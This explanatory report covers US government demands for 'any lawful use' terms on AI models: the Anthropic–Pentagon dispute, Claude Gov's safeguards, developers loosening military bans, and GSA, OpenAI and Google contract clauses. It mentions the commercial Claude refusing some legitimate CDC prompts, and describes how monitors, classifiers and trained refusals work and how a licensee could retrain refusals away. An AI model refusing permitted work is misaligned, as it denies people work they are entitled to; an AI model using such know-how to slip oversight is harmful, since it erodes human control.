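# State and military demands for AI without usage restrictions

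## How usage limits on AI models work, and how the Pentagon buys AI

Governments buy large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, for defence, intelligence work and policing. A government may want to use a model for anything the law allows, while the developer wants to keep some limits of its own. The outcome affects how much a government can do with few people. Watching a population or fighting a war has until now required many people to cooperate, and a model can do part of their work.

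The best-documented conflict of this kind set Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, against the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). After their talks failed in February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is an official finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it lets the government exclude the supplier from contracts. Anthropic sued, and the litigation made public technical details of military AI that suppliers and armies usually keep secret.

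A developer's usage policy sets out what customers may not do with its model. The policy can be a published document or a contract term, and each prohibition in it is a usage restriction. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over two of these restrictions. The first banned mass domestic surveillance, meaning the collection or analysis of information on a large part of a state's own population without individual suspicion. The second banned fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Both can serve as anti-concentration limits, which are restrictions meant to stop AI from helping a few people take power or keep it unchecked. The Pentagon instead wanted an "any lawful use" term (officials also say "all lawful uses"), which lets the state use a model for any legal purpose, even one the developer's usage policy prohibits.

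### Where a limit can sit

A usage policy has no effect on a model unless it is enforced. Enforcement can come from the model's training, software that monitors traffic, the customer's promise to comply, or control over the computers that run the model.

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Only someone who can retrain the model can change this tendency, which in most cases means the developer. Because refusals are built into the model, they work on any network without monitoring, which is a great advantage for a developer that sells to secretive customers. But they sometimes fail. Models generate answers by sampling from probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses on two tries, as Anthropic acknowledges in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the filing that opened its lawsuit. When a refusal fails, the model does the task,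 and only the user knows unless someone else keeps and reads the logs.

It is also hard to train a model to refuse mass surveillance, because a request to summarise one person's phone records looks the same whether an agency suspects that person or is working its way through a city. Mass surveillance is defined by its scale and legal basis, and a model that handles one file at a time may have no information about either. Training works much better for prohibitions when a single request is enough to reveal a violation, such as a ban on helping to design a nerve agent.

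Classifiers, which are separate programs that score prompts and outputs for signs of forbidden use, can do some of what training cannot. They can in principle detect a pattern across thousands of requests. Some only keep a record, while others can block an answer. Whoever operates them chooses what they look for, who reads the scores and whether they may block answers. A developer that operates the classifiers can see a breach and stop it, but if the customer operates them, the developer is in effect relying on the customer to inspect itself.

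The two sides can change a contractual usage limit only by agreement. The customer knows whether it is complying. The developer can learn of a breach through an audit, if the contract allows one, or from someone who discloses it. After a breach, the developer can sue or end the business relationship, but in classified work the evidence for a lawsuit may be secret.

Much of a developer's power to enforce usage limits also depends on where its model is hosted. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs, adjust its classifiers and, as a last resort, disable a customer's access because of how the customer used the service, which is called a service cutoff. On another company's cloud, the developer needs that company's help, or a right in their agreement, to do the same. On a classified network, the state and its cleared contractors decide who gets in, and the developer may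 have no practical power after delivery. These arrangements overlap, since a commercial cloud company can run the hardware of a classified network. Even when a developer owns the servers, whether its staff may read what soldiers type also depends on the contract and on security rules.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic built Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers, with feedback from those customers. The Pentagon has had it since March 2025. Its uses include intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Anthropic's public statement of February 2026. The fullest public account of its safeguards is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin signed on 27 August. Most of the technical detail comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's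 head of public sector. He had an interest in showing that his company could not interfere with military systems, but the government offered nothing to rebut him.

Claude Gov has looser trained limits than the commercial model. Anthropic states in its complaint that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests that involve classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. The commercial model's limits can obstruct government work. In 2025, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Legitimate users with unusual needs see such refusals as malfunctions, and the developer comes under pressure to remove them.

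Classifiers on the commercial model can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block an answer or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so if they pointed to a surveillance programme, only people on the government's side of the network could find out.

Anthropic also loosened its usage policy for military work. Its standard policy forbids, among other things, designing weapons and surveilling people without their consent. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare remained throughout. The district court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical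 means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, stated in a declaration that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in new versions. According to Ramasamy, a deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, and has to train a new one to replace it entirely. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company took the same position before a federal appeals court in April and denied having any "kill switch".

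The developer can therefore still act only through the replacement model, by deciding how to train it and whether to offer it. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before they approve it, using prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The tests may not catch everything. The district court remarked that many defence technology vendors could try to slip in unwanted functions undetected, but it found no reason to think that Anthropic would. If a developer openly trained its next model to refuse surveillance work, the customer could reject that model and keep the old one.

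So on a classified network the supplier has to rely on the customer's word. Anthropic had only a promise that the Pentagon could have broken without the company's knowledge, though critics complain of a "vendor veto", meaning a supplier's power to forbid a lawful state use of its product. The promise was probably still worth something, because government lawyers read contracts, and officials who meant to ignore the two bans would have had little reason to spend months trying to remove them.

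### How the Pentagon buys models

The promise also came partly through other companies. The government often signs defence contracts with a prime contractor, which is responsible for the whole job and buys parts of it from subcontractors. Claude reached classified networks through this kind of arrangement. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built it into the software that defence and intelligence staff use there, and Amazon's cloud division supplied infrastructure for Claude Gov, as Anthropic noted when it announced its own Pentagon award in July 2025. It was the companies running these platforms that agreed to Anthropic's military usage policy. Michael himself said the terms were in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". A limit set this way also depends on the company in the middle, which has its own business with the Pentagon to protect.

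Entry to this market is slow. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. In June 2025 it also obtained the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work. Officials granted both while Anthropic's terms included the two bans.

Standard defence contracts make it hard for a supplier to stop work during a dispute. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis of military AI contracts, Trope points to the disputes clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchases. The clause requires a contractor to keep working diligently until the dispute is resolved, a requirement seldom found in commercial contracts. A contractor that stops is probably in breach, and it also damages the performance record that officials consult before making the next award.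 A developer that discovered a forbidden use under a standard defence contract could therefore have to keep serving the customer during the dispute, unless it had negotiated a right to suspend service.

Trope also says the Pentagon wants licences that let it modify and upgrade AI systems with or without the original contractor. The motive is old and has little to do with usage policies. The armed services have bought aircraft and vehicles that they could not maintain as they wished because the manufacturer kept the rights to the technical data. But a right to modify a language model could also cover the limits trained into it. A customer with that licence, a copy of the model's internal parameters and the skill to retrain it could remove its refusals without asking anyone.

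The Pentagon has often used prototype other transaction agreements for the newest models. These agreements are legally binding and pay for research and prototypes, but they are exempt from some of the regulations that govern traditional contracts, according to Calibre Defence's *Defence AI*. Less of their text is standard, so more depends on what the two sides negotiate, including usage restrictions.

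On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth at most $200 million, though news coverage often treats that ceiling as the size of the deal. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 committed to Anthropic at signing and the same sum to Google, about 1 percent of each ceiling. The money was for prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains". Anthropic planned to fine-tune some of its prototypes on Pentagon data, which means training them further for particular military tasks. This is another point at which a model's trained limits can shift.

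These awards were one of several channels. CDAO was already offering commercial models to military headquarters through an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage, and to other users inside data platforms such as Advana and Maven Smart System. A developer's model can therefore reach the Pentagon through several channels, each with a different contract and host, and a restriction in one channel may not apply in the others.

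GenAI.mil is the route with the most potential users. The Pentagon opened this website in December 2025 to give its whole workforce access to commercial AI, starting with Google's Gemini. Google Cloud (2025) put that workforce at 3 million civilian and military personnel and said the service would use its own government-authorised commercial cloud, so Google both develops and hosts Gemini here. The Department of War has certified the tools on the site for Impact Level 5, a security grade that covers sensitive but unclassified information. Versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the intended uses of the ChatGPT version. Most of this is office work, but office work includes sorting and summarising records about people, so a platform for unclassified data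 could still be used for surveillance.

By the Pentagon's count, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months, DW reported in May 2026. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, to supply products through the site, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had begun talks about a GenAI.mil version of Claude in the autumn of 2025, and during those talks the Pentagon first told the company to give up its usage restrictions.

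## How developers relaxed their bans on military use, 2018 to 2025

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all loosened their limits on military work between January 2024 and February 2025, before the Pentagon first told Anthropic to give up its usage restrictions in the autumn of 2025. No government is publicly known to have threatened any of them before they did so. In 2018, by contrast, Google's staff had made it give up a Pentagon contract.

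### Google leaves Project Maven

Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned the following month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and it published a set of AI principles days later, on 7 June, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

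In the principles, Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", AI likely to cause overall harm, and AI whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

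These pledges were narrow. In the same text, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The phrase "principal purpose" was also open to interpretation, since software that sorts drone footage can help find a lost hiker or a missile target. The pledges covered only what Google itself built and deployed, and were not contract terms limiting how a customer could use a general-purpose tool.

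Google tied its surveillance pledge to international norms, so a programme that was legal in the customer's own country could still violate the pledge. Later limits often lacked this strength. But Google never defined the norms, and nobody outside the company could enforce them.

### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI replaced this with a rule against using its service "to harm yourself or others", which gave "develop or use weapons" as an example but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes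 the January 2024 revision only as clearer and more specific to each service.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first explained the change by telling The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. In an email sent after the article came out, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work and cited cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a fuller version of the statement, published in Army Technology, OpenAI said it was "already working with DARPA" and was unsure whether its ban on "military" uses allowed this. OpenAI had therefore begun work that its policy may have prohibited before it changed the policy.

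OpenAI's old ban may never have had much force. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it intended to enforce the ban, and US military personnel appeared to be using ChatGPT for paperwork already, based on some of the custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform. Still, critics and employees could cite the written ban to press the company to comply.

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, objected that the new text put compliance with the law ahead of safety. She pointed out that developing weapons and fighting wars are often lawful, so a policy that requires only legality prohibits much less than one that bans those activities by name. Critics of "any lawful use" terms made the same objection two years later. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the narrower word "weapons" would let OpenAI support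 command-and-control systems, and considered it disingenuous to treat those systems as separate from the weapons they direct. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, found the new language vague and questioned the timing, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza.

OpenAI kept its ban on developing or using weapons, and Felix said it applied to the military too. He would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. The October version of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) also bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that include national security.

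OpenAI has since described its limits as more constant than they were. OpenAI (2026) wrote in a letter to Amnesty International of a "long-standing approach" and said that its policies had "long prohibited" automating such decisions without human review. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) partly supports this, since it lists "high risk government decision-making" among the disallowed uses. But the company did not mention in the letter that it had once banned military use outright.

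### Anthropic and Meta make exceptions for governments

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had no general ban on military use, but it prohibited particular activities, including designing or using weapons, covert tracking, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications". It also prohibited almost all law enforcement use, though US police could use Claude for back-office work such as accounting, and for a few kinds of analysis such as locating missing persons.

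The next version took effect on 6 June 2024 and kept these bans in slightly different words. According to Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), the company opened the back-office exemption to police in more countries and added a ban on identifying content for a government to censor.

A more important change for military customers was a clause in one archived copy of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024). It lets the company agree different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. Anthropic also keeps an archived copy with the same effective date but without the clause, and neither copy shows which came first. The company probably added the clause later without changing the date, because it did not mention the clause when it announced the revision in May but repeated it in later documents. Once the clause was in place, readers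 of the public policy could no longer tell what a particular agency was allowed to do.

Anthropic described its first exceptions the same month in *Expanding Access to Claude for Government*. They allowed carefully selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as exposing human trafficking and covert influence campaigns, or warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. Anthropic said it made the exceptions so that its terms would fit governments' needs, missions and legal powers. It kept its bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

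In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud division. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) lists quickly processing large amounts of complex data among the intended tasks. An Anthropic employee checked internally and reported that the June terms still applied to the partnership.

But the exceptions kept growing. The Washington Times (2025) reported that when Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it expected agencies to use the models for strategic planning too. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's public account hardly changed, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated what the company had agreed to. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page from March, still gives foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of a permitted exception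 and still lists "malicious cyber operations" among the remaining bans. Its one addition to that list is domestic surveillance, which by then was at the centre of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

Meta made a similar exception on 4 November 2024, three days before the Palantir announcement. The licence for its Llama models, which anyone can download, prohibited using them for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Meta kept that wording but exempted US defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, explained the exception in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, arguing that responsible use of open models promotes global security and helps the United States in the race for AI leadership.

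Assaad (2024) objected in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy and posed a moral dilemma for everyone who used the software. Meta was legally free to waive its own licence terms, so her criticism is stronger as a point about what the ban had become. If warfare was too dangerous a use for Llama, it was still dangerous when the user was Lockheed Martin. After November 2024 the ban mainly determined whose military could use the model, and even that was hard to enforce because people run Llama on their own computers. The exemption mattered most to large contractors, whose lawyers would not let them ignore a licence.

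### Google drops its pledges

Google was the last of the four to relax its ban. On 4 February 2025 it removed from its principles the whole list of applications it would not pursue, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, described a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that supports national security.

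In the new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", a phrase it had also used in 2018. These are standards for how Google should work, and a weapon can meet them. Under the 2018 text, Google would have had to argue that the product was not a weapon.

The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some Google staff, complained that the company had not consulted employees or the public. Human Rights Watch said the reversal showed that voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Unlike in 2018, Google did not back down. Its management had already shown less tolerance for protest in April 2024, when it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

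### Why the companies changed their terms

The companies mostly say that their view of national security changed. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI attributes the "evolution in our approach" to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats. This is plausible up to a point, since a developer gives up little by banning military use while its models are too unreliable for serious military work. But OpenAI did not give this explanation in January 2024. The one project it cited then was defensive, and the company could have permitted it with a narrow exception of the kind Anthropic wrote five months later, but it deleted the whole ban.

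The prospect of contracts better explains what OpenAI did. In *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, Palazzolo interpreted the new wording at the time as a possible way into the lucrative defence market. Anthropic announced its exceptions in the same post that advertised two Claude models on Amazon's cloud marketplace for US intelligence agencies. Meta presented its exemption with a list of partners that, according to Fortune (2024), included Accenture, Deloitte, Microsoft and Oracle.

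The sums were small at first, however. Even in the July 2025 awards, the Pentagon committed little money at signing, and Meta does not charge developers for Llama. If money was the motive, the companies must have been thinking of later sales or their standing with the government. Companies do not always put contracts first, either, since Google gave one up in 2018 when enough of its staff objected.

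Developers publicly cited competition with China only late in this period. Clegg invoked a global race in November 2024, and Google did the same three months later. OpenAI's statements of January 2024 and Anthropic's post of June 2024 do not make this argument, though it may have influenced those companies privately.

The influence of rivalry between the developers is harder to document, because none of them cited a competitor's decision. The timing suggests that rivalry may have played a part, since Meta and Anthropic made announcements in the same week and Google followed after all three rivals had acted. But a common cause, such as better models or growing interest from the Pentagon, could also explain the timing. Rivalry does at least explain why a ban became harder to keep. Once one capable supplier accepts military work, a company that refuses loses the business without keeping AI out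 of the military.

Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance despite these pressures. In September 2025 it simplified its policy's wording on law enforcement but said it was not changing what was allowed. It continued to restrict surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. That month Gizmodo, citing a Semafor report, wrote that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by these rules and that the Trump administration was annoyed. Commercial interest and rivalry both favoured giving way, so the company most likely kept the limits because its leaders believed in them.

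## What an "any lawful use" clause says

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon extended the demand it had made of Anthropic to every company that sells it AI. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a memorandum to his senior officials and commanders, that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put "standard 'any lawful use' language" into any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services, without distinguishing office chatbots from systems that help choose targets.

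Hegseth did not define the phrase or supply the wording. "Usage policy constraints" clearly covers a written prohibition such as Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance. It may also cover refusals, since a model trained to follow its developer's policy is arguably constrained by it. Hegseth also addressed training elsewhere in the same paragraph, where he rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Suppliers could therefore read the order as a demand about contracts or about the models themselves.

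Other parts of the memorandum affect how much such a term benefits each side. Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute, and he told the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with his directives. Some limits on military AI are only department policy, so the Pentagon can loosen them without asking Congress. He also wanted modular systems whose components the Pentagon can quickly replace, which weakens the position of a supplier that objects to a use. But he also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, which requires the developer's cooperation with every update.

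### The parts of the clause

The most detailed public text of an "any lawful use" clause is in a draft by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government. GSA published the draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March for contracts that mostly serve civilian agencies. GSA later rewrote it, but the original is still useful because it covers questions that Hegseth left open.

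The first is who may use the model. Under the draft, any body entitled to buy through GSA could let its authorised staff and contractors use it. GSA did not mention subcontractors among the users, but it covered those on the supply side by making the company that signs the contract responsible for the compliance of any "Service Provider", meaning a company that provides, operates or licenses the AI without being a party to the contract. A developer that sells through another company, as Anthropic did at the Pentagon, would have come under pressure from that company to comply.

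The government would have received an "irrevocable" licence to use the model "for any lawful Government purpose" for as long as the contract lasted. The licence would have let it connect the model to other government systems. An agency could have bought a model to draft letters and later linked it to a database of travel records, if the law allowed it.

GSA did not name anyone to decide whether a purpose is lawful. In practice, an agency's own lawyers decide first. A supplier that disagrees can start a dispute, but the standard disputes clause requires it to keep working in the meantime. To know whether there is anything to dispute, the supplier also has to know what the agency is doing, and the draft would have made that difficult. The supplier's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. The government would have owned the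 prompts, answers and logs, and the supplier could use them only to perform and support the contract, or for other purposes the contracting officer approved in writing. The supplier would probably have needed that approval to check whether the agency was following a usage policy.

A licence for all lawful purposes does not by itself cancel a usage policy attached to the same contract, so a court might have to reconcile the two. GSA removed this uncertainty by giving its clause precedence over any conflicting policy or commercial terms of the contractor or developer.

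GSA also tried to stop refusals. The model "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but GSA did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the internal numbers set during training. These provisions conflict when refusals are trained into the model. A developer could comply by switching off a filter, but a model with trained refusals would still break the rule, and its developer would have no duty to retrain it. GSA did not define "discretionary", although the word presumably excludes refusals that a law requires.

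Only the government had an express right to suspend use of the model. Because the licence was irrevocable, a developer that disabled an agency's access over a lawful use would probably have breached it.

An agency could still have accepted a developer's limits, because GSA let the agency and the developer revise the licence, including the ban on refusals, in each order. But the developer would have had to negotiate its limits separately for every order, and they could not revise the rule that gave the clause precedence.

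### The civilian clause in force

GSA gave up the broad licence after suppliers objected to the March draft. The 17 June revision would allow the government to use a model only for the purposes and scope of work defined in the contract or order, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

Lawyers disagreed about whether GSA had kept the ban on refusals. According to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA removed it. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, thought it remained in paragraph (b). Wiley is probably right, because paragraph (b) of the June text contains definitions, as the quotations in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*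 (2026) show.

The Coalition, which represents companies that sell to the government, was more worried about the precedence rule. Many of its members build products on models that other companies develop. They would be liable for breaches of the clause but often have no access to the model and too little bargaining power to make its developer comply.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it still overrides contractors' commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The government may now suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June version allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed performance problems. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the main changes since June and does not mention a return of the "any lawful Government purpose" licence, so the narrower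 licence probably stands. GSA does not treat every limit on a model as an obstacle, since contractors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails.

The narrower licence also makes the precedence rule less likely to override usage restrictions. A developer's ban on surveillance conflicts with the government's terms only if those terms call for surveillance. An agency that wants surveillance can still write it into the scope of work, but the supplier can then see that purpose before signing.

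The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, it covers new GSA solicitations in which a language model is a material feature of the purchase and will handle government data, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. It is a class deviation, so it works as agency policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment but gave no dates when it issued the clause. The civilian clause now in force probably no longer contains an "any lawful use" term, while Hegseth ordered such a term for every Pentagon contract.

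### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with models for classified networks, as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon were failing over Anthropic's two bans. The next day, OpenAI published several paragraphs of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and it added two more on 2 March. The rest of the contract is not public. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

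The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", operational requirements and established safety protocols. The contract also contains prohibitions, but in the February text nearly all of them depend on what the law or Pentagon policy already requires. One of OpenAI's declared red lines is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract bars the system from independently directing them only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Likewise, it reserves other high-stakes decisions for a human only where existing rules do.

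The February limits on surveillance work similarly. When the Pentagon handles private information for intelligence purposes, it must comply with the main intelligence statutes, a presidential order, its own directives and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons (broadly, citizens and permanent residents). But the sentence ends "as consistent with these authorities", so monitoring that follows the listed rules is probably allowed. The Pentagon may use the system for domestic law enforcement only where permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws.

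Because the contract restates these laws, the Pentagon would breach it by breaking one of them, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract. But OpenAI could not use the February text to stop a lawful programme that crossed its red lines. The Decoder made much the same criticism, writing that "all lawful use" leaves "plenty of wiggle room".

The March amendment is stronger. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also accepted that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which includes phone locations and other data that anyone can buy from data brokers. The state can often buy and analyse this data legally, so the amendment appears to forbid something the law allows.

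The Pentagon could still argue that the ban forbids only unlawful surveillance, because it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". That reading would make the sentence about purchased data nearly pointless, which is a good reason to reject it, but OpenAI could have avoided the argument by leaving the phrase out. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may also exempt information about Americans that the Pentagon collects while watching someone else. The ban covers only US persons, which generally excludes foreign students and other temporary residents.

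OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's models without a new agreement. This could matter more than the wording on surveillance, because it keeps the models away from the agencies whose main work is intelligence. But OpenAI reported the assurance in its own words and did not include it in the contract language it published.

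OpenAI also relies heavily on technical safeguards. It says it will supply the models only through the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety systems, run and update its own classifiers, and involve staff with security clearances. If this is accurate, OpenAI can see and block far more than Anthropic could. OpenAI claims on this basis that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's. As written, though, Anthropic's two bans were stricter, since they applied whether or not the law required them.

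The published paragraphs of the contract do not include OpenAI's right to run these safeguards as it likes. This could create a conflict if a classifier blocks a lawful use that the contract permits. OpenAI evidently believes that its discretion would prevail, but outsiders cannot check this. Its argument about weapons is also incomplete. OpenAI reasons that a cloud-only agreement excludes fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model running on the device itself, but a weapon with a reliable network connection could in principle receive its targets from a model in a data centre.

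### Google, xAI and other suppliers

Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April 2026 to make Gemini available on classified networks, Tom's Hardware reported. The contract is not public. The news outlet The Information, citing one unnamed person, first reported that the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) repeated that account, and a source confirmed its substance to Axios.

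Google apparently gave up the technical control that OpenAI says it kept. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, says Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to a "consensus" that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". The words "should not" express a view about what is right, so a customer that acts otherwise may not be in breach of anything. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

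Google kept the freedom to turn down particular projects. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware cites. But declining a project does not restrict how customers use the models a company supplies. If a customer has a general-purpose model under a broad licence, it may be able to use that model in a drone system that the company declined to build.

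Even less is known about xAI. Reuters and the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) both report that it has an agreement for classified work, but neither gives the terms. The terms for Microsoft, Amazon and the other suppliers the Pentagon announced in May do not appear to be public either.

The texts and reports compare as follows.

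| Agreement or clause | Limits beyond the law | Limits that restate the law | Technical safeguards | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA draft, March 2026 | None by default | Use must be lawful | No policy-based refusals, but no duty to retrain | Full public text |
| GSA clause, in force since October 2026 | Probably only the purposes in the contract | Use must be lawful | Ban on refusals probably gone | Public clause |
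| OpenAI, February 2026 | None clear in the published paragraphs | Weapons, high-stakes decisions, intelligence, policing | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own classifiers and cleared staff | Excerpts; safeguards as OpenAI describes them |
| OpenAI, as amended in March 2026 | Domestic surveillance, including with purchased data; no use by intelligence agencies | As in February | As in February | Excerpts; the limit on agencies as OpenAI describes it |
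| Google, April 2026 | None reported as binding | Use must be lawful | Google adjusts its settings on request | Press reports |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Press reports of the deal's existence |

### Contracts that name the law on a given date

A limit that restates the law normally changes when the law does. If Congress loosened a surveillance statute, a contract that required only compliance with "applicable law" would loosen too, and the developer would have no say. OpenAI says its contract prevents this by referring to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to keep to the present standards even if the rules changed.

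A contract can refer to the law and policy in force at the time of use, or to the versions in force on a fixed date. For example, the Pentagon might have to test weapons under a 2023 directive and later replace it with one that requires less testing. If the contract refers to the directive in force at the time of use, the lower standard applies at once. If it fixes the 2023 version, the contract still requires the old level of testing, so a clause that once only restated the rules now restricts the Pentagon more than law or policy does. The developer risks little by fixing the date, because the Pentagon would have to obey any stricter new law anyway.

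*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) addressed this question two days after OpenAI published its terms. It highlighted the phrase "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". This phrase is a problem for OpenAI's claim because "applicable law" usually means the law that applies when someone acts.

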